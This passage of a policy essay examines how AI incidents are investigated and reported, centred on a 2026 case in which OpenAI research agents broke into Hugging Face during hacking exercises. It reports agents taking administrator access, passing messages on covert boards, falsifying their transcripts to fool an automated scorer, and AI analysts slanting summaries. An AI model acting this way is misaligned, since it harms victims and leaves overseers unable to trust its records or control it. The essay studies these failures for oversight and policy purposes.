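The investigators also had no access to the main model. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, closed it to research, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a defensible precaution for a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it stopped the investigators from rerunning the incident with one condition changed, for instance by giving the same model a solvable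 exercise to see whether it still cheated. A developer could address both concerns by keeping such a model on isolated computers where investigators can test it under supervision.

### OpenAI investigates itself

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The outside investigators had not seen it beforehand, and their job did not include confirming its claims. OpenAI drew on the investigators' work and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But OpenAI was still investigating itself, and it decided what to ask about its own conduct and what to publish.

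The result was franker than a cynic might expect. OpenAI describes a series of warnings that it failed to act on adequately:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking exercises. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
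- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used.
- On July 7, it resumed the exercises. The events that led to the break-in began the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time how significant the agents' communication was. The company concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

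Only OpenAI could have assembled this chronology so quickly, which is a reason to include the developer in any investigation. But the chronology covers the company's own decisions, where it has the greatest stake in the findings and METR had no mandate to check them. An accident investigator would want to know why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, and what the people who restarted the exercises in July knew about the message board. The NTSB pursued such questions at Boeing and Uber. OpenAI has said that it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, but it is conducting that review itself.

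The technical report also contains little evidence that readers can check. Forlini notes that it omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face had included code and evidence from its systems in its account a month earlier. METR's answer to the question about instructions fills part of this gap. The agents were told to solve each exercise only in the intended way and warned that they would fail if they used another, so they had not simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

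### Redactions and good relations

OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. When OpenAI removed other information, the two sides tried to find wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing.

Because they might have failed to agree, the report opens with a statement about redactions. The investigators say that, except where they explicitly note otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." METR had used a similar statement in its risk report on the four developers. Such a statement lets investigators warn readers about an important redaction without revealing what was removed. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators mention it, they could not honestly have made the statement.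 Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

Some of OpenAI's cuts are visible. The company removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. Paraphrases give outsiders less evidence, especially for judging whether an agent meant to deceive anyone.

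OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgments in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

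The footnote is unusually candid, and it is the best available evidence of a weakness in investigation by invitation. OpenAI paid METR nothing and did not need to threaten it. The prospect of losing access to the next incident was enough to influence the report's emphasis and tone. Those matter because the report runs to 91 pages, and most people who hear about it will learn only what its opening pages stress. NTSB investigators don't have this worry, because the board does not need a manufacturer's invitation to investigate a crash.

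### Falsified records and AI analysts

Because the agents believed the scoring system would read their transcripts, some looked for ways to change what the transcripts showed. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain passages that do not match what the agent did. The investigators found only small and obvious falsifications, which seemed to be tests. In these cases, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, not human readers. But more skillful falsifications would have been harder to find, and the AI tool that searched for falsifications missed several that the investigators later came across.

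The records also had more ordinary defects. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the test environment had sometimes reset itself. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI made its copy of the message board on July 20, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

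The three investigators also had far more evidence than they could read in six days, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors, and they expect that others remain.

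The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summarized a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the act sound too concerning, because other agents had approved of the act. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if one had. They still consider an investigation like this one completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

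A developer that wants others to believe its records should copy them, as events happen, to a system that its agents can neither change nor delete. It should also preserve everything at the first sign of trouble. OpenAI saved the compromised software's storage on July 5, but a protected copy of the later message board would also have helped investigators. Records that someone else holds are especially valuable. For example, Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the intruders on July 13, and the agents' transcripts supported that date.

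AI analysis needs similar checks. Investigators could mix in transcripts whose contents they already know, count how many the AI analysts misread, and publish the error rate. They could also have a rival developer's model repeat the most important searches, since it would be less likely to share the first model's blind spots or biases. People would still need to read a random sample of transcripts in full, rather than only the most interesting excerpts, which an AI analyst has usually chosen.

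### Objections and replies

Critics of the investigation mostly praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms. They asked why outsiders had studied only a single week when agents had been misbehaving since May and had later compromised OpenAI's own systems. Some said a report should not be called independent if the company under examination could redact it. They added that OpenAI could punish an unwelcome report by not inviting anyone next time, and that it had gained good publicity from outside scrutiny at little risk. Some wanted the law to require an outside investigation of any incident above a certain severity.

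METR responds that early access for outsiders is very valuable and that OpenAI was forthcoming, adding data and time when the investigators asked. It calls the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI accurately described the work as a third-party assessment of the models' behavior and did not claim that METR had audited the whole affair.

METR's defense is convincing if the alternative was no outside inquiry, because the public learned a good deal that it would otherwise have heard only from OpenAI or not at all. But the investigation is a worrying precedent, because another company could offer six days and a fixed list of questions and call that normal practice. Relying on invitations also leaves out any incident that a company keeps to itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that researchers later uncovered an earlier episode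 that OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which its agents had taken over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits.

### Evaluators inside the company

One way to improve on short visits is to have outsiders working inside the company before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued for this in September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo points out that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who have the same access as an employee.

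Two chief executives promised something close to this on September 12. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators would work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and could publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access." Ten days later OpenAI set out principles for the evaluators' work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

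OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The agreements give these outsiders much more access than the investigators had in August, but less than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay with similarly limited access.

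| Arrangement | Time inside | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
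| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations mainly with pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Permanent, according to Anthropic's pledge | "Employee-like" | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has promised not to exercise editorial control |

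The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so under these terms Transluce could study a similar model, find the same tendencies and be unable to tell the public. It would still be useful for Transluce to give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as the terms provide. Transluce can also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

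Assessors also face restrictions on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

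Even when investigators are allowed to interview employees, they may not be able to publish what they learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it would work poorly for an incident, where an engineer's memory may be the only evidence of why the company restarted a test. Investigators could then publish the engineer's account only if the company confirmed it, even if it embarrassed the company.

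The November agreements go further than the August investigation in one respect, because they let METR study training. The August terms put training off limits, although the cause of the Hugging Face attack probably lies there. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error which behavior earns rewards. It will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the program as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not fulfill Altman's pledge.

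Anthropic has promised outside evaluators more access. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. METR's team began receiving this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Uncomfortable findings do become public. A recent outside report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development alarmed some people in the field, according to NPR.

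But Anthropic does not quite promise employee-level access either. It compares the evaluators' access with that of its risk-assessment teams, who may not see everything that the engineers training a model see. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what information embedded evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings. The company and the evaluator therefore decide between themselves what "employee-like" means, and a company that grants access voluntarily can later narrow it.

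Embedded assessors would be well placed to help after an incident, because they would already know the systems and might notice the first signs. They are less suited to leading the investigation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or refute a developer's safety claims. If they confirmed that a monitoring system worked and it then missed an attack, they would have a reason to defend their earlier judgment, as would a regulator who had accepted the developer's safety plan. The company would need to bring in different outsiders to find out what went wrong.

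## The case for confidential government channels and the case for open files

When a developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into someone else's computers, it must decide whom to tell and how much to say. For most of 2026, developers made that decision largely by themselves. Some officials and researchers want them to report promptly and privately to a government agency. Others argue that companies and agencies miss some incidents and keep quiet about others, so people will believe only records that outsiders can examine.

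### Reasons to report in private

A good report on how an AI agent escaped contains enough detail for readers to repeat the attack. The weakness the agent used may be in software that many other organizations run, and the victim may not have fixed it yet. A company can give a government agency the details immediately, and the agency can warn others who are exposed. In a public report, the company would have to omit the details or wait until the weakness is fixed.

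An agency that hears from every developer could also see patterns that no single company can. Hoefer expects a collection of reports to show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which behaviors look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. Intelligence agencies could compare the reports with what they know about foreign models but would never publish.

The government could then act on what it learned. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before deploying an advanced system and notify an agency of any incident afterward. The agency would help revise the developer's security and safety procedures, which a member of the public who learned of the same incident could not do.

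An opinion article in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, goes further and calls for a weekly council of technical leaders from the main US laboratories and senior intelligence officials to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible dangerous explanations, with the evidence for and against them. Weighing explanations this way is a sensible approach to ambiguous events. But the laboratories would help to judge their own incidents, and nobody outside the council could notice its mistakes.

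Supporters of confidential channels also expect companies to be more candid in private, because plaintiffs can use a frank public report against them. They expect a legal safe harbor to increase that candor. This is plausible, but the main evidence for it comes from aviation. Few confidential AI reports exist to compare with public ones, and companies can also be candid in public. OpenAI, for example, admitted several missed warnings in its public account of the Hugging Face attack.

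### The federal guidance of October 2026

The most detailed American advice on handling such incidents is the guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued on October 16, 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The guidance defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed breach of the operator's rules, including implicit ones. The agencies distinguish this from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system commits the breach, which need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might move machinery, contact outsiders or spend money without permission.

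A control near miss is an event that created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. For example, accidentally leaving a test environment connected to the internet might qualify even if no agent used the connection.

After an incident, the developer should preserve the evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. It should also write an after-action report on what happened, how staff responded and what needs to change. Some of this advice would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where agents falsified passages in their own transcripts. The developer should strengthen its controls before letting the agents resume work. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the agencies want senior executives, once they know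 the risks, to take part in decisions to pause or restart.

Under the last three practices, developers should coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance therefore supports confidential reporting without treating it as a substitute for publication. It also sets up channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. But the guidance is voluntary, and it leaves severity scores for future work, so it gives no common threshold for reporting.

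### The White House process

The White House has gone further, at least in its language. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that any developer whose model is involved in an incident must disclose it at once and repair the damage promptly. Days later, according to Hoefer, the task force chose Emil Michael, the senior Pentagon official for research and engineering, to work out how laboratories should alert the federal government to hacks, breaches and similar events.

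Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks to CISA. But Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule needed to apply it was still waiting for White House review in November. Even once applied, CIRCIA would put the duty to report on the organization under attack. If a developer's agent attacked a power company, the developer would not have to report the attack under CIRCIA, although it would hold most of the evidence about why the agent did so.

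### Thresholds and deadlines

Most of the binding rules in the United States come from state law. California's SB 53 already applies, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring or medical devices.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
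|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
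| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | Two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses, voluntarily | None | NIST, the NSA and CISA |

These legal channels are largely confidential. California exempts incident reports from requests under its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. Californians may therefore never learn which company reported what, even though reporting is mandatory. The AI Office must also protect trade secrets and other confidential material that developers give it.

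California's threshold is high. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an event is a critical safety incident only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
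- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test of such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

This wording explains how California officials could conclude that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. Nobody died or was injured, so the descriptions that require physical harm don't apply. The break-in also fell far short of a "catastrophic risk," which the law defines as a danger such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

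The deception rule comes closest to applying. Some agents falsified their transcripts, and the exception for deliberate tests of deception would not clearly cover them because OpenAI had designed the exercises to test hacking. But someone would also have to show that the falsifications revealed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That judgment is difficult to make in 15 days, and the developer would make it first. A 15-day deadline counted from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, would have expired on August 4, before METR's count of falsified transcripts became public on August 26.

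New York and Illinois will require reports sooner, but a shorter deadline makes no difference if an incident doesn't have to be reported. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold that the three states share. An earlier version of New York's law would not have helped, because its threshold was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Making near misses reportable, as GovAI proposes, would change far more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

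### Vague duties in the EU

The EU's list of serious incidents covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside all of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

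OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face and used the EU's reporting system for its agents' takeover of a German wiki. It did not file a formal report on a later discovery involving RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The public learned this only because a journalist asked, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed it to the news site Euractiv. Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company must report it, so OpenAI's decision does not by itself show that it broke the law.

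The AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about their summer incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an episode in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the requests in October and said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

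The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6, although some reports described these requests as an investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings in December or possibly January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

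The companies could contest such a fine on the grounds that the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to such failures.

The inquiry shows one advantage of a confidential channel to a body with power: the AI Office could demand more information if it found OpenAI's account incomplete, where a newspaper could only complain. But outsiders do not know what the companies replied, and a formal case would mainly decide whether the companies broke the law. It might also establish the causes, but without giving anyone else the evidence to check them.

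### Three clocks

A reporting deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident, which may be long after it happened. Hoefer distinguishes between the time until someone detects the incident, the time until the affected organization hears about it, and the time until the public does. Three delays from 2026 had different causes.

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Because the delay came after OpenAI knew of the breach, a short initial report with a firm deadline would have addressed it directly. Agreeing in advance on a monitored address would also have helped.

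Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Notifying a regulator privately would not necessarily have shortened that wait, and it might have given Google a reason to think it had done its duty.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police mostly shows a failure of detection. The police complained about a delay from July to early October, but Anthropic didn't notice the tip until late September, so a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have saved days at most. For the police to find out much sooner, Anthropic would have needed better monitoring, or the police would have needed to recognize that an AI system had written the tip and know whom to ask about it.

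A law with a single deadline therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved. Legislators could also require companies to record all the dates, including when the event occurred, to explain any long gap between them, and to notify victims directly. In the Medicare case, the victim was the Australian government, which would not have been notified by a report to California, even one filed on time.

### What companies and officials missed

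People who want open records can point to how the public learned about the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face detected the intruders in its own systems and cut them off a week before OpenAI connected them with its test. *The Wall Street Journal* asked about Gemini before Google had commented. In the case of the German wiki, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that no monitoring system caught the agents. Two outside researchers found the episode by searching the internet. In September, six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages.

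The wiki case also shows why outsiders have trouble telling a missed incident from a concealed one. The Next Web stresses that monitoring failed, while Nolan's account says OpenAI kept quiet about the episode. Both could be true if the company learned of it late and then said nothing. An investigator with access to dated internal messages and alerts could settle the question, but the public can only compare the company's statements from different times.

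Companies probably miss a great deal. According to Johnson, many of their own researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess, but the researchers would not need to guess so broadly if they had reliable monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers now relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because there was too much data for people to read.

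The government agencies that would receive confidential reports can miss problems too. *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) describes how a CISA contractor left passwords and access keys for the agency's systems in a public online folder for almost six months. The security company GitGuardian found the folder, which held 844 megabytes of sensitive data, and asked the journalist Brian Krebs for help reaching CISA. The agency answered quickly but took more than 48 hours to cancel many of the exposed keys. It later admitted that it could handle reports from outsiders better. Although the leak did not involve an AI agent, it shows that a cybersecurity agency can be slow to receive a warning about its own systems, and CISA's new channels for AI incidents may have similar weaknesses.

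The record does not show that outsiders always do better. Anthropic itself disclosed the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. GovAI notes that government evaluators also revealed some recent incidents. Nobody can calculate what share of incidents outsiders find, because the number of undiscovered incidents is unknown.

Without access to company records, outsiders will also keep missing incidents that leave no recognizable traces on public sites. Researchers could find the wiki takeover because it happened on a public website, but they could not have found the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by searching the internet. An agent's false tip to the police looks like any other tip until someone traces the sender.

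### What public records contain

The AI Incident Database is the best-known attempt to gather public accounts of AI failures. It accepts reports from anyone and publishes a ranking of its top contributors to encourage wider coverage. Its editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. This definition is much broader than California's and, unlike the EU's, includes near misses.

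The word "alleged" reflects that the database collects accounts of an event, including conflicting ones, without deciding which is true. It also hosts several classification schemes because people may reasonably classify the same incident differently. One scheme describes the type of harm. Another describes the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of failure, and marks each label as known or potential. No scheme covers the whole database, so a count of incidents by cause would be incomplete.

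The database is therefore useful for learning that something happened, or that similar things have happened before, but much less useful for learning why, since news reports rarely include an agent's logs. Because it relies on press coverage, it is also more likely to include a hacked government portal than a thousand small billing errors.

Companies' reports to investors fill few of these gaps. Researchers searched companies' securities filings for 307 AI incidents and could identify only four. Omitting the other 303 may have been legal. Listed companies in the United States must disclose what is important to investors, and a harm that is serious for one customer may be trivial for a large company's finances. Disclosure rules written for investors therefore cannot replace incident reporting.

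### What the UN panel could conclude

Published evidence lets outsiders examine a company's explanation. On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, released its first thematic brief, which covered the Hugging Face attack. The panel had no power to demand OpenAI's logs or run its models. The brief came out less than four weeks after reports from OpenAI and METR, which, along with Hugging Face's own account, made up most of the public evidence.

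*Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (UN Economic Commission for Africa, 2026) summarizes the panel's main findings. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that the attack combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's default interpretation was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried about training, because current methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they do. It also concluded that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can reliably keep agents under control.

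The public record supports some of these findings better than others. OpenAI's own chronology of missed alerts is good evidence of weak security. There is also good evidence that the agents knowingly broke the rules, because they had clear instructions to solve each exercise only in the intended way. The role of training is much less certain. OpenAI had barred METR from examining how the behavior arose, so the panel could say, as Bengio did, that the attack raised serious questions about training, but it could not identify which part was at fault.

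Even so, forty experts from many countries could assess the incident, and readers can check their reasoning against the same reports. If OpenAI had sent its findings only to the AI Office or to CISA, the panel would have had little to work with besides Hugging Face's account.

### Private first, then public

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Regulators could adopt a similar rule for AI incidents. The company would warn affected organizations at once, send the government a preliminary report within days, and publish an account by a fixed date. The date would have to be fixed because otherwise the company could always say it was not ready. It can repair a hole in its network quickly, but it may need many months to change a model's tendencies.

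Security does not require companies to withhold everything in the meantime. Hugging Face published code and evidence within weeks of the attack, while OpenAI later withheld even its exact prompt, which probably would not have helped a hacker much. An agency that had seen the complete evidence could judge whether such an omission was necessary, which outsiders cannot do.

Delaying publication would not resolve the problem of candor, since engineers who expect their statements to appear in 90 days may be as guarded as those who expect them to appear tomorrow. Regulators could publish logs and chronologies after a delay and keep interviews private for longer. Publishing logs also raises privacy concerns, because they can contain messages from people who had nothing to do with the incident.

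Agencies could make a smaller change immediately by keeping a public register of the reports they receive. Each entry would give the company's name, a one-line description of the incident, and the dates when it happened, when the company detected it and when the victims learned of it. The register would reveal few security secrets, and a researcher who discovered an incident could check the register instead of asking a spokesperson whether the company had reported it.

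## Does it matter who houses and pays the investigator?

Someone has to pay whoever keeps such a register or investigates the incidents on it. Supporters of an independent board assume that people more readily believe an investigator with no stake in the answer. UFO inquiries offer a rough test of this assumption, because governments have housed them in an air force, a university, a space agency and a defense department. In some accident inquiries, critics challenged the investigators' independence while the work was under way. A few experiments have also measured how readers react to an investigation depending on who conducted or paid for it.

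### The Air Force investigates its own airspace

The US Air Force began studying "flying discs" after a wave of sightings in the summer of 1947. Its first full project, Sign, started in January 1948 in Dayton, Ohio, where a small intelligence staff evaluated reports that might concern national security. They seriously considered that the objects might be advanced Soviet aircraft. Edward Ruppelt, who later ran the Air Force's UFO work, wrote that some of them drafted a secret estimate that the objects came from other planets. He said the Air Force chief of staff rejected the estimate for lack of proof, but no copy of it has surfaced.

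Project Grudge took over in February 1949. Ruppelt described its staff as starting from the premise that UFOs could not exist. That August they attributed the sightings to misidentified ordinary objects, mild mass hysteria, hoaxes and mental illness, and recommended a smaller effort, although they had failed to explain about 23% of the cases. The Air Force closed Grudge in December, revived it in October 1951 and replaced it with Project Blue Book in March 1952. The evidence had changed little between Sign and Grudge, but the investigators' attitude was very different. AARO acknowledges that the leaders of the government's UFO inquiries had personal views that led them to particular conclusions.

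Blue Book's staff had to decide whether UFOs threatened national security and whether any showed technology beyond what scientists knew. Neither task required them to explain every sighting to the satisfaction of the person who reported it. Ruppelt ran an energetic office for a time, but for most of the 1960s a handful of people handled hundreds of reports a year. J. Allen Hynek, the astronomer who advised them, eventually complained that the staff was too small and lacked the scientific training for the work.

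A bigger problem for the project's credibility came from outside it. In January 1953 the CIA convened five scientists under the physicist H. P. Robertson, who spent four days reviewing a selection of the best cases. The Robertson Panel found no evidence of a direct threat, but it worried that a large number of false reports could overwhelm military communications during a Soviet attack. It advised the government to strip UFOs of their "aura of mystery" through training and debunking, and suggested watching civilian UFO groups. The CIA kept its own role and the full report secret for years. By 1954, Air Force rules let bases tell reporters about sightings they had identified as familiar objects, but only a little about those they could not explain.

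The panel's advice was reasonable for air defense but terrible for an investigation, because an office that is supposed to calm the public has a stake in ordinary explanations. Skeptics will discount those explanations even when they are right, as most of Blue Book's probably were. When the Air Force closed the project in December 1969, it had recorded 12,618 reports and listed 701 of them, or 5.6%, as unidentified. Hynek objected that the staff had counted many merely possible explanations as solutions. The low percentage is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the staff had explained the rest.

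### Borrowing a university's independence

By 1966 the Air Force wanted to hand the study of UFOs to someone the public would believe. One of its advisory committees had recommended paying universities to study selected sightings, and that year Congress held a hearing after the press ridiculed the suggestion that marsh gas explained some sightings in Michigan. Several universities declined the job. The University of Colorado accepted in October, under a contract that eventually exceeded $500,000. Edward Condon, the physicist who led the study, seemed an excellent choice. He had run the National Bureau of Standards and had publicly stood up to Congress's anti-communist investigators, so few people would have expected him to take orders from the Air Force.

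The contract gave Condon's team a good deal of freedom to hire specialists and examine cases as they saw fit. The trouble came from inside the university. In August 1966, before the university took the contract, an assistant dean, Robert Low, wrote a memorandum to two administrators who were weighing the risk to its reputation. Low expected almost all the staff to be nonbelievers. The "trick," he wrote, would be to describe the project so that "to the public, it would appear a totally objective study," while scientists would see nonbelievers doing their best to be objective with almost no expectation of finding a saucer. Low then became the project's coordinator.

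A member of the team found the memorandum in 1967, and it reached critics outside the project. In February 1968 Condon fired two staff members, David Saunders and Norman Levine, for helping to pass it on. Condon's administrative assistant resigned soon afterward, complaining that the staff lacked confidence in Low. That May, *Look* magazine published the story under the title "Flying Saucer Fiasco," eight months before the study's findings became public.

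The memorandum proves that an administrator who later helped run the study expected a negative result and had thought about how to present it, but not that any finding was wrong. Low was trying to win over nervous colleagues, and his defenders read "trick" as meaning a knack. Condon said he had not seen the memorandum until early 1968. The scientists who analyzed the cases also left many unexplained, which would be unlikely in a study rigged to debunk them. Condon's remarks are better evidence of prejudgment. In January 1967, three months into the work, he told an audience in Corning, New York, that he was inclined to recommend that the government get out of the business, and added that he was not supposed to reach a conclusion for another year.

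Condon also wrote the report's opening pages, the part most people would read, and concluded there that 21 years of UFO study had added nothing to scientific knowledge and that more of it probably could not be justified. Critics compared these conclusions with the later chapters. The analyst of a 1956 radar and visual sighting at Lakenheath, England, thought it fairly probable that at least one genuine UFO was involved. Another investigator found that every factor he examined in two photographs from McMinnville, Oregon, was consistent with the witnesses' account of an extraordinary object, though he later lost confidence in the case. In 1970, a committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics noted that about 30% of the study's cases remained unexplained, and thought this justified further research.

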